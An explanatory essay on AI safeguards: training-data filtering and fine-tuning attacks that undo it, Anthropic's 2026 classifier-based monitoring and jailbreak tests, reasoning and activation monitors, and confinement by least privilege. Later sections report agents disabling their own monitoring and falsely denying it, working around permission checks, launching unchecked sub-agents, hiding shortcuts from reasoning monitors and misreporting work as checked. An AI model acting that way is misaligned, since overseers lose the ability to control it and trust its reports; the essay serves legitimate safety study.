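The training data ran to more than 400 million documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers built a two-stage filter. In the first stage, a simple program searched for about 6,000 terms common in writing about biological threats, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the work. It passed any document with fewer than two of the terms, about nine in ten. In the second stage, a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 examples assessed the remaining documents to separate the worrying ones from ordinary biology. The filtering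 used less than 1 percent as much computing power as the training.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the main data and 9.4 percent of the more specialised material used at the end of training. For another model, the team kept the same filtered main data but used the classifier on the specialised material, and removed only 5 percent of it.

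The WMDP biology questions were an awkward test of what a model doesn't know. Each offers four answers, so guessing should score 25 percent, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a trained model's signals for a chosen subject.

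The filtering did not appear to lower overall performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge. But the team left virology and medical genetics out of its general tests because they overlap with the material it wanted to remove. That is reasonable, but it means the results do not show what a virologist would lose by using the filtered model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98 percent of the documents it was looking for, but its precision was only 44 percent, meaning that more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

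Next the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering works differently from unlearning, since the filtered models had no hidden knowledge for the unrelated text to restore.

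The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the documents with errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This didn't help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### What 10,000 steps are worth

Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05 percent of the models' training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable texts could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run a few thousand more.

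They expect collecting the texts to be harder than training the model on them. The WMDP questions and documents, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Collecting good material on a real weapon might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. If so, the scarcity of those texts is a filtered model's main protection, and the cost of training adds much less. An expert with a private collection of them could get around the filtering with little trouble, but would also have less need of the model.

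An easier way around the filter is to give the model the information along with the question. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, the filtered models answered well even though they had never learned the facts. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering, but no combination held up against an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

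This matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can search the web for what it doesn't know. The team replies that a person who could use the same search tool would gain little from the model. That is right for a single fact on a single page. It is less convincing when the task is to find fifty papers, notice which ones conflict and fit the rest together, because a capable agent may do that much better than its user.

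In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that companies may be treating it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models improve.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filters also vary a lot in how well they work. In August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published an experiment of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cut a model's WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the filter removed a third of what the model knew above chance:

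(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33 percent

The other two-thirds remained. The model lost nothing significant on tests of harmless subjects, so a stricter filter might have removed more, though the model might then have done worse on those tests. The team also learned that filters are hard to test. It had no labelled documents, so it used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. The classifier that did best on these invented documents didn't help with real ones. When the researchers used it as a second check, the trained model's weapons score rose slightly.

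Filtering training data is difficult partly because a single document can mix useful and unwanted material. If an article on growing lettuce without soil contains one sentence on food poisoning, a developer who filters whole documents must either discard the article or keep that sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead and tested two methods. In the first, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the second, the researchers replace those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

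The models were too small to have any real weapons knowledge, so the researchers removed medical knowledge and tried to keep biology, which is a realistic test because the two subjects are so closely related. To label individual words, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They picked out 600 features that respond to medical content and marked the words that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring words. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that needs little compute to go through the whole data set. The classifier judges words in context because "virus" can mean a pathogen or a malicious program.

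They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, blanking out the medical words left a model that predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The word-filtered models scored around chance on medical licensing questions, and an answer from one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". They also did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in more distant subjects.

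Filtering's advantage over unlearning in resisting fine-tuning depended heavily on the kind of filtering. For the largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after blanking as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The second figure is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The results do not contradict each other, because the experiments differed in subject, model size and method of unlearning, but they suggest that a tenfold advantage may not hold for every filter.

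Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The models with blanked-out words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and did not start refusing ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused almost as many ordinary questions as medical ones. A model can apparently learn to recognise a subject as unfamiliar, which is enough for refusal, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

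### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering training data withholds virology knowledge from every user, including those with good reasons to ask about it, which is why Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument". A developer could train a second model for approved laboratories, but would have to pay for another training run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a model with dangerous knowledge and one without it from a single training run. The method adds small modules to the model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The developer can then switch that module off for the public and leave it on for a laboratory. In the paper's tests, this worked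 about as well as training five separately filtered models and used a fifth of the training compute.

Training with separate modules also tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. When the researchers labelled only half the data, ordinary filtering let most of the unwanted learning through, because it treated every unlabelled virology paper as safe. On the removed subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an unfiltered model that was 85 percent of the way through training, compared with 60 percent for the model with modules. The modules probably helped because, once one has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too.

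Shilov and colleagues used a similar method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. The method required about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general ability.

A removable module still requires some oversight, because someone has to decide which laboratories to trust. But vetting each customer is much less work than checking every request.

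### Do larger models stay ignorant?

Today's leading models are far larger than any of these, so the trend with size matters more than any single result, and it looks encouraging at first. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As size increased, the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else. Rathi and Radford found the same with medicine. Roland's team suggests this happens because small models improve mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text. Large models have already learned that and improve by picking up facts about particular subjects, which a filter can withhold.

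But the gap measures how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one of the same size, and it can widen even while the filtered model improves. The October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues found this in protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use such models to design and study proteins, and someone could misuse them to make a virus more dangerous. The team removed all viral proteins from the training data and compared filtered and unfiltered models, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the filtered model's rose by 0.071. Filtering removed about two-thirds of the improvement, but the larger filtered model was still more useful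 to a misuser than the smaller one.

Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered model had performed best, while performance on the influenza family hardly changed.

The protein study also tests what happens when the missing data are easy to get, since most protein sequences are public. Fine-tuning on them restored the ability to predict viral sequences in models of every size. By the team's conversion rate, this cost around $1 for a model with 150 million weights, $15 at 650 million, and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion. If the cost kept rising roughly in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one would cost perhaps $8,000 to fine-tune. That would deter a casual misuser but hardly a government or a well-funded group. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the models tested, and the team trained each model only once.

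The trend may also reverse above a certain model size. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. No one has published a test of this on a model close in size to the leading ones.

### Why open-weight models need filtering most

A company that keeps its weights private can also check requests with classifiers, ban users and correct a mistake the same day. Filtering the training data gives it another defence when the classifiers miss something.

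A company that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all of these safeguards, because it can't monitor or recall the copies, and users can delete any classifier that came with the model. Any remaining protection must be in the weights themselves, and filtering the training data has so far produced the most durable kind. Time is also short, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months and keep acquiring the abilities that worried the closed models' developers.

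A released model's defences also stay as they were on the day of release, while computing gets cheaper and search tools get better. A developer who finds a gap in the filter can fix the next model, but attackers can keep the old one.

Some developers of open-weight models filter their training data. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the models trained on filtered data. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viruses out of the training data.

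Outsiders can rarely tell how much this achieved. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' statements in 2025 and found that none said precisely what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* team, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive". Data described as "filtered" may also still contain weapons knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to specific harms for future work.

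Maiwald's team concludes that developers may also have to control access to the models, or to the data someone would need to retrain them. Controlling the data looks promising. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models did worse on those families and about as well as before on the others, which suggests that a model needs examples of a family to become good at it. Restricting new data on a few dangerous viruses could therefore keep future models from becoming good at those viruses without hampering most of biology. It would not help with sequences that are already public, and someone would have to guard the restricted data for as long as it remained dangerous.

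### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering works best when a harm depends on specific facts that appear in relatively few documents. One example is the recipe for an obscure toxin, which a model is unlikely to work out from unrelated text.

Filtering training data works badly for habits such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained with less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. Their explanation is that a habit does not require precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere; it can be insulting with ordinary words, for example. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

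Hacking ability is even harder to keep out of a model, because most of the skill is ordinary programming. Finding a security flaw requires reading a program closely, working out what it will do with unexpected input and noticing where that differs from what its author intended. A programmer fixing a bug does the same thing. A developer could filter descriptions of known attacks out of the training data, but a model that learned programming well from the remaining data could still find new attacks. Filtering out programming as well would remove one of the main things customers pay for. In the chemical plant analogy, hacking ability is closer to the flammability of petrol, which makes it useful as fuel, than to the intermediate stored at Bhopal.

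Switching off the cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built made their model worse at predicting the text of cybersecurity papers. This doesn't show that the model became worse at finding flaws in code, because a model can be bad at the first task and still be good at the second. The researchers warn that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. Developers also now train models extensively on programming tasks after the first stage of training, and filtering the original texts doesn't remove what a model learns from those tasks.

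The line between facts and skills is not fixed either. A model that reasons well can work out some missing biological facts from general principles, as the scientists who discovered them did. As models get better at this, a developer would have to remove more ordinary biology along with the dangerous part.

Hardly anyone has tested filtering as a defense against the AI system itself. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. A model that had never read how its monitors operate would have to work that out for itself. But deception, like hacking, draws on abilities that a useful assistant needs, such as predicting what people will believe, so filtering would probably slow a capable model rather than stop it.

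The cyber ability that Anthropic tried to reduce in Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 is therefore the kind that filtering handles worst.

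## Reducing a capability or monitoring its use: the Claude releases of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic tried two ways to make models with dangerous hacking skills safe to sell. In April it released a model whose hacking skills it had tried to weaken during training. In June it released a far more skilled model and relied mainly on monitoring to control how people used it.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

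The sequence began on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to offer to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity.

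Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, but also from using it for legitimate work. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier Claude models at ordinary programming, reasoning and research assistance, and few people who wanted those abilities were interested in hacking. Anthropic therefore wanted a way to release models this capable more widely.

### How much did the training reduction achieve?

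Claude Opus 4.7 went on general sale on 16 April, according to Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned in parentheses that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them without lowering its other abilities. It did not describe the method or claim that the experiment had worked. Anthropic also added automatic checks that blocked high-risk requests and invited security professionals to apply for an exemption.

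CyberGym is the obvious place to look for an effect. Each of its 1,507 tasks describes a known flaw in a real program, which the model has to trigger. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent, against 73.8 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the commentator thezvi, likewise described the two Opus models as similar in cyber ability.

These scores do not show how much the training reduction achieved. The drop from Opus 4.6 is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, and it might disappear in a second run. Even a reliable drop would be hard to interpret, because Opus 4.7 was a better programmer than Opus 4.6, and finding flaws is largely programming. Without the reduction, Opus 4.7 might have scored 80 percent, in which case the reduction removed about seven points, or it might have scored 73 percent anyway. Comparing it with Mythos Preview doesn't help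 to settle this, because Mythos Preview was a more capable model in general.

To measure the effect, Anthropic would need a comparison model trained in the same way but without the reduction. The researchers who tested data filtering had such models, but these were small and cheap to train. If Anthropic applied the reduction only late in training, it could save a copy of the model just before that point and finish training the copy without it. That would cost much less than a second full training run.

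CyberGym may also be the wrong test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models gives results on two harder tests, in which a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. One, ExploitBench, awards up to 16 points for progress towards an exploit in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The other uses the equivalent part of Firefox, without some of the browser's usual protections.

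| | CyberGym | ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | Firefox attempts that gave a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 5.56 | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 9.90 | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 10.75 | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 was only five points behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym but produced working Firefox exploits about an eighth as often. A training method that removed the ability to build exploits but not the ability to find flaws could therefore do a lot of good while hardly changing a model's CyberGym score. By September Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its reports because the scores no longer distinguished the best models from each other.

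There is better evidence that the reduction left Opus 4.7 with a lot of ability. Anthropic later wrote a set of realistic offensive tasks to test its monitoring, and made them easy enough that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. An automated attacker then got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent of the short tasks in the set, even with the model's normal safeguards running. Opus 4.7 could still help with a cyberattack after the training, so the training was not a capability limit.

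### One model sold as two products

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifted in Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Because the two have the same weights, removing an ability in training would have removed it from both. Monitoring let Anthropic sell the full ability to defenders while trying to keep it from everyone else.

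The safeguards are mostly classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they pass it to a weaker model instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. At launch, the weaker model was Opus 4.8. Other classifiers detect work on developing leading AI models and distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. In the version for software developers, the system blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback.

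This arrangement combines reduced capability with monitoring. Opus 4.8 lacks some of Fable 5's skills, so an attacker who reaches only Opus 4.8 cannot extract them. But a classifier decides which model answers, so the limit applies only if the classifier catches the attacker's request.

The cyber monitoring has two stages. As a model processes text, it calculates a huge number of intermediate values, called activations. A probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in these values, checks all traffic for signs of cyber misuse. This takes little extra computation because Fable 5 calculates the activations anyway. The probe sends suspicious conversations to a second language model, which examines them more carefully. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block each conversation.

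Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden conversations, then added disguised versions of them and attacks generated by its automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since those would allow large-scale abuse.

Monitoring can also be slow to detect misuse in long tasks. In Anthropic's ExploitBench run, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3 percent), but only after an average of 27 turns. The first steps of building an exploit can look like ordinary debugging, so a classifier may need to see much of the work before it can recognise the purpose.

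### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for both single-task and universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on only one task is a minor problem, but a universal jailbreak unlocks nearly all of a model's blocked abilities and could let an attacker use the model as if it had no safeguards.

Participants in a public competition made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. All of the roughly 2,000 submissions to a smaller private competition failed. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded on 73 percent of the short tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8, and 5 percent with Fable 5.

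The competitions tested the safeguards less severely than real attackers would. Participants could not run large automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and the public competition used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch safeguards and got answers to some single offensive questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt one successful attack to the launch version.

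These results support Anthropic's modest forecast that the safeguards should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That delay is useful only if someone notices the attack and fixes the gap before the attacker can exploit it widely.

The 57 percent for Opus 4.8 also matters because a criminal with a simple task did not need to break Fable 5's safeguards. The same company was selling Opus 4.8, an older and less protected model. The classifiers restrict access only to the skill that Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8, so they make little difference to what a criminal can do on simple tasks.

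### The suspension in June

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had learned of a way round the safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

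Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. It found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still trained another classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

The episode shows one advantage of monitoring over a limit in the weights. Anthropic repaired the gap in under three weeks without retraining the model, and every user got the repair at once. The drawbacks were an interruption for every customer and a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

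Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks measures severity partly by what an attacker could already do with other tools. One hypothetical example is a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw. The grade depends on the gap between the model and other available tools, which changes whenever a competitor releases a new model. A developer could relax some safeguards as that gap closes, but the reason would be that the harm had become easier to do with other tools.

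### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic's early figures showed the classifiers diverting fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions. At 5 percent, a user would have a 64 percent chance of at least one diversion in 20 sessions (1 − 0.95^20) if diversions were independent. In practice, they were concentrated among people who worked in the affected subjects, so a novelist might never have been diverted. Biologists were diverted constantly because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, as the company acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

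False alarms are hard to avoid because malicious requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so a human reviewer would see about a hundred harmless requests for every malicious one.

Anthropic deliberately made the problem worse by setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, a small trick that gets a request past the classifier may unlock only something harmless. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted soon after the launch that the filters appeared quite sensitive and that examples of them triggering were spreading online.

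Monitoring also reduced privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. An attacker can split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests, and connecting them requires a record of them all. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it.

Security teams also lost a legitimate use of the model, because Fable 5's classifiers were designed to block penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. A classifier cannot determine from the text of a request whether the company has agreed to the attack, so Anthropic addressed the problem by vetting customers.

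### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic at first tried to limit Fable 5's help with developing leading AI models without telling users. In the company's original description, reproduced by Willison (2026), the model would still answer such requests, but less effectively. The methods included altering the user's request and using steering (adding numbers to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

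This was a temporary reduction in capability, triggered by monitoring. Because the reduction was hidden, attackers would find it harder to learn what triggered it, but paying customers could not tell an ordinary bad answer from a deliberately weakened one. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. It apologised and replaced the hidden limits with the visible fallback, warning that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean accepting more false alarms.

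### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic spent the next five months making the monitoring more precise. In August it rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks to a weaker model in its tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about their blood tests. Requests for professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

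Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic also introduced protections for businesses that did not want it to keep their data.

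Much of the improvement came from setting a more precise limit on finding flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may look for flaws in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute it. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The rule is imperfect, since attackers can read open-source code too, but it helps defenders more than attackers.

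Anthropic also uses the unrestricted model, Mythos 5.1, in a narrower product called Claude Security. The product scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, which a person then reviews. Customers get the results of the model's cyber skill but cannot direct the model freely.

The underlying skill grew with each release. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98 percent of the Firefox attempts, up from 88.4 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic reduced false alarms but kept a wider buffer for Fable 5.1 than for its less capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same arrangement of one model with strong safeguards on the public version and expanded programmes for vetted users.

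Anthropic's choice of monitoring makes commercial sense, because weakening a model in training also makes it less useful to Glasswing's defenders. But monitoring protects only the copies that Anthropic runs. In June the company judged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The stolen model would run without Anthropic's classifiers, but if it had never learned the biology, the thief would at least have to train it in the subject first.

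### Human reviewers

Classifiers do most of the monitoring because there is too much for people to review. In the example above, a million requests produced 10,098 flags. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, a day's flags would take about 105 people working eight hours each. An AI company with many millions of requests a day would have to hire thousands of reviewers.

People therefore mostly review small samples, unusual cases and patterns that appear over days. This helps a company ban an abusive customer or collect examples for the next classifier. It rarely stops an attack in progress, since an agent can finish a job long before anyone reviews it.

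Businesses that use agents face the same difficulty on a smaller scale when an employee has to approve an agent's work. The employee often relies on the agent's own account, which may be wrong. In June, Anthropic documented shortcomings of Mythos 5, including one case in which it reported a software release as healthy without checking properly and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

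*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 paper, argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities oversight requires, and suggests that oversight will get worse with time. This is plausible, because a programmer who only approves an agent's code gets less practice at writing code, and so at seeing what is wrong with it. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct changes in a row also has little reason to check the next one carefully. More reliable agents could make this worse, because reviewers stop expecting mistakes when they are rare. Companies could keep reviewers alert by slipping known errors into the work, as airports test security screeners with fake weapons, or have reviewers do some tasks without an agent. Both would take up some of the time that agents were supposed to save.

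### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This can reveal a bad intention before the model acts on it, when a monitor that saw only actions would find nothing wrong. Monitoring the reasoning works best on hard tasks, where a model needs to write down intermediate steps to succeed.

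The weakness of monitoring a model's written reasoning is that the reasoning can be incomplete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, gives a clear example. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, so anyone watching only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. But the share of shortcuts that such a monitor would miss, because the model didn't mention them, rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

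Training rewarded text that did not mention shortcuts, and the model could earn that reward by not mentioning the ones it took, so it did not need any wish to deceive. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer therefore has to leave some incriminating text alone to keep the reasoning informative.

The rule is easy to break by accident. Anthropic reported that technical errors had exposed Mythos 5's written reasoning to its training signals in a small fraction of cases, as had happened with some earlier models. It also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was denser, contained more jargon and was harder to interpret than its predecessors' reasoning, but it did not attribute this to the errors.

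Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at finishing a hidden side task without detection. On LinuxArena, a test of such hidden tasks, Mythos 5.1 went undetected by the monitor, Opus 4.8, in 22 percent of attempts without written reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. Mythos Preview had gone undetected in 15 percent of attempts against the older Opus 4.6, so the stronger monitor offset much of the new model's greater stealth.

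Anthropic calls this weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor. Another test, SHADE-Arena, showed no increase over Mythos Preview. The researchers had also told the models to hide what they were doing, so the results measure ability and do not suggest that the models behave this way in ordinary use. Still, a company that monitors models with other models has to keep improving the monitors as the models improve.

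### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads a model's activations does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's researchers used such methods to study cases where Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. They found signs that the model internally represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. They also found that it sometimes recognised that it was being tested without mentioning this in its reasoning.

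Fable 5's first-stage probe already reads activations in every conversation, but it only has to recognise a type of request, and Anthropic can train it on many examples. Detecting a hidden intention is much harder, because researchers have few confirmed examples to train on, and a pattern that indicates deception in a test may mean something else in real use.

Newer tools translate activations into ordinary text, producing something like a summary of what the model is representing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on these tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, because a translation can be convincing but wrong, and researchers often have no independent way to check it. For now, reading activations is a good way to find cases that deserve a closer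 look, but the other cases still need to be monitored.

### Agents that interfere with their monitors

All these methods work only if the monitor keeps running. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were only trying too hard to finish their work, but had no satisfying explanation.

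The motive matters for predicting what an agent will do next, but much less for monitoring. Overseers lose the same information whether an agent switches off a monitor because the monitor slows down the job or because the agent is hiding a harmful plan. The false denial is more worrying, because overseers who have lost their monitor may have little evidence except the agent's own account.

Anthropic's internal monitoring found similar behaviour in Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and all seemed aimed at completing the user's task. At that rate, ten million agent outputs a day could include up to a thousand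 such incidents.

The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in an October review of Anthropic's risk report that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. An agent that disables a monitor may never be counted. Developers can reduce this risk by running the monitor on a separate system and giving the agent no permission to change it or its records, but the monitoring then depends on limiting what the agent can access.

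## Confining AI agents, and what happened when confinement failed

Confinement limits what an AI agent can reach, so that it cannot switch off its monitor or damage anything else outside those limits. Bostrom's "boxing" was an early proposal for confining AI, but the methods developers use today are much older and come from ordinary computer security.

### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. A program that prints payslips needs to read salary records but not change them. If the program goes wrong, or a criminal takes control of it, it can do only the damage its permissions allow.

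A developer can confine an AI agent by giving it an account that can open only certain files, running it in a sandbox, or cutting off its internet access.

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers' questions about their orders. The agent has to read the order database, but the shop doesn't want it to change anything. The shop could simply tell it not to. The agent would probably obey nearly always, but a customer might trick it with a cleverly worded message, or it might delete what looked like a duplicate order to be helpful. If it broke the rule once in 100,000 conversations and held 10,000 a day, it would alter the records about every ten days.

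The shop could instead give the agent a read-only account. The agent could still send a command to delete an order, but the database would check which account had sent it and reject it. The limit would work equally well against an honest mistake and a hidden plan, because the check wouldn't depend on the agent's reasons.

The shop would no longer have to trust the model not to change its records, but it would have to trust the database software and whoever set up the account. If that person left an administrator's password in a file the agent could read, the agent could use it to get around the limit. A read-only agent could still reveal one customer's address to another, or persuade an employee to delete an order. It also could not correct a misspelt address, so someone at the shop would probably want to make an exception eventually.

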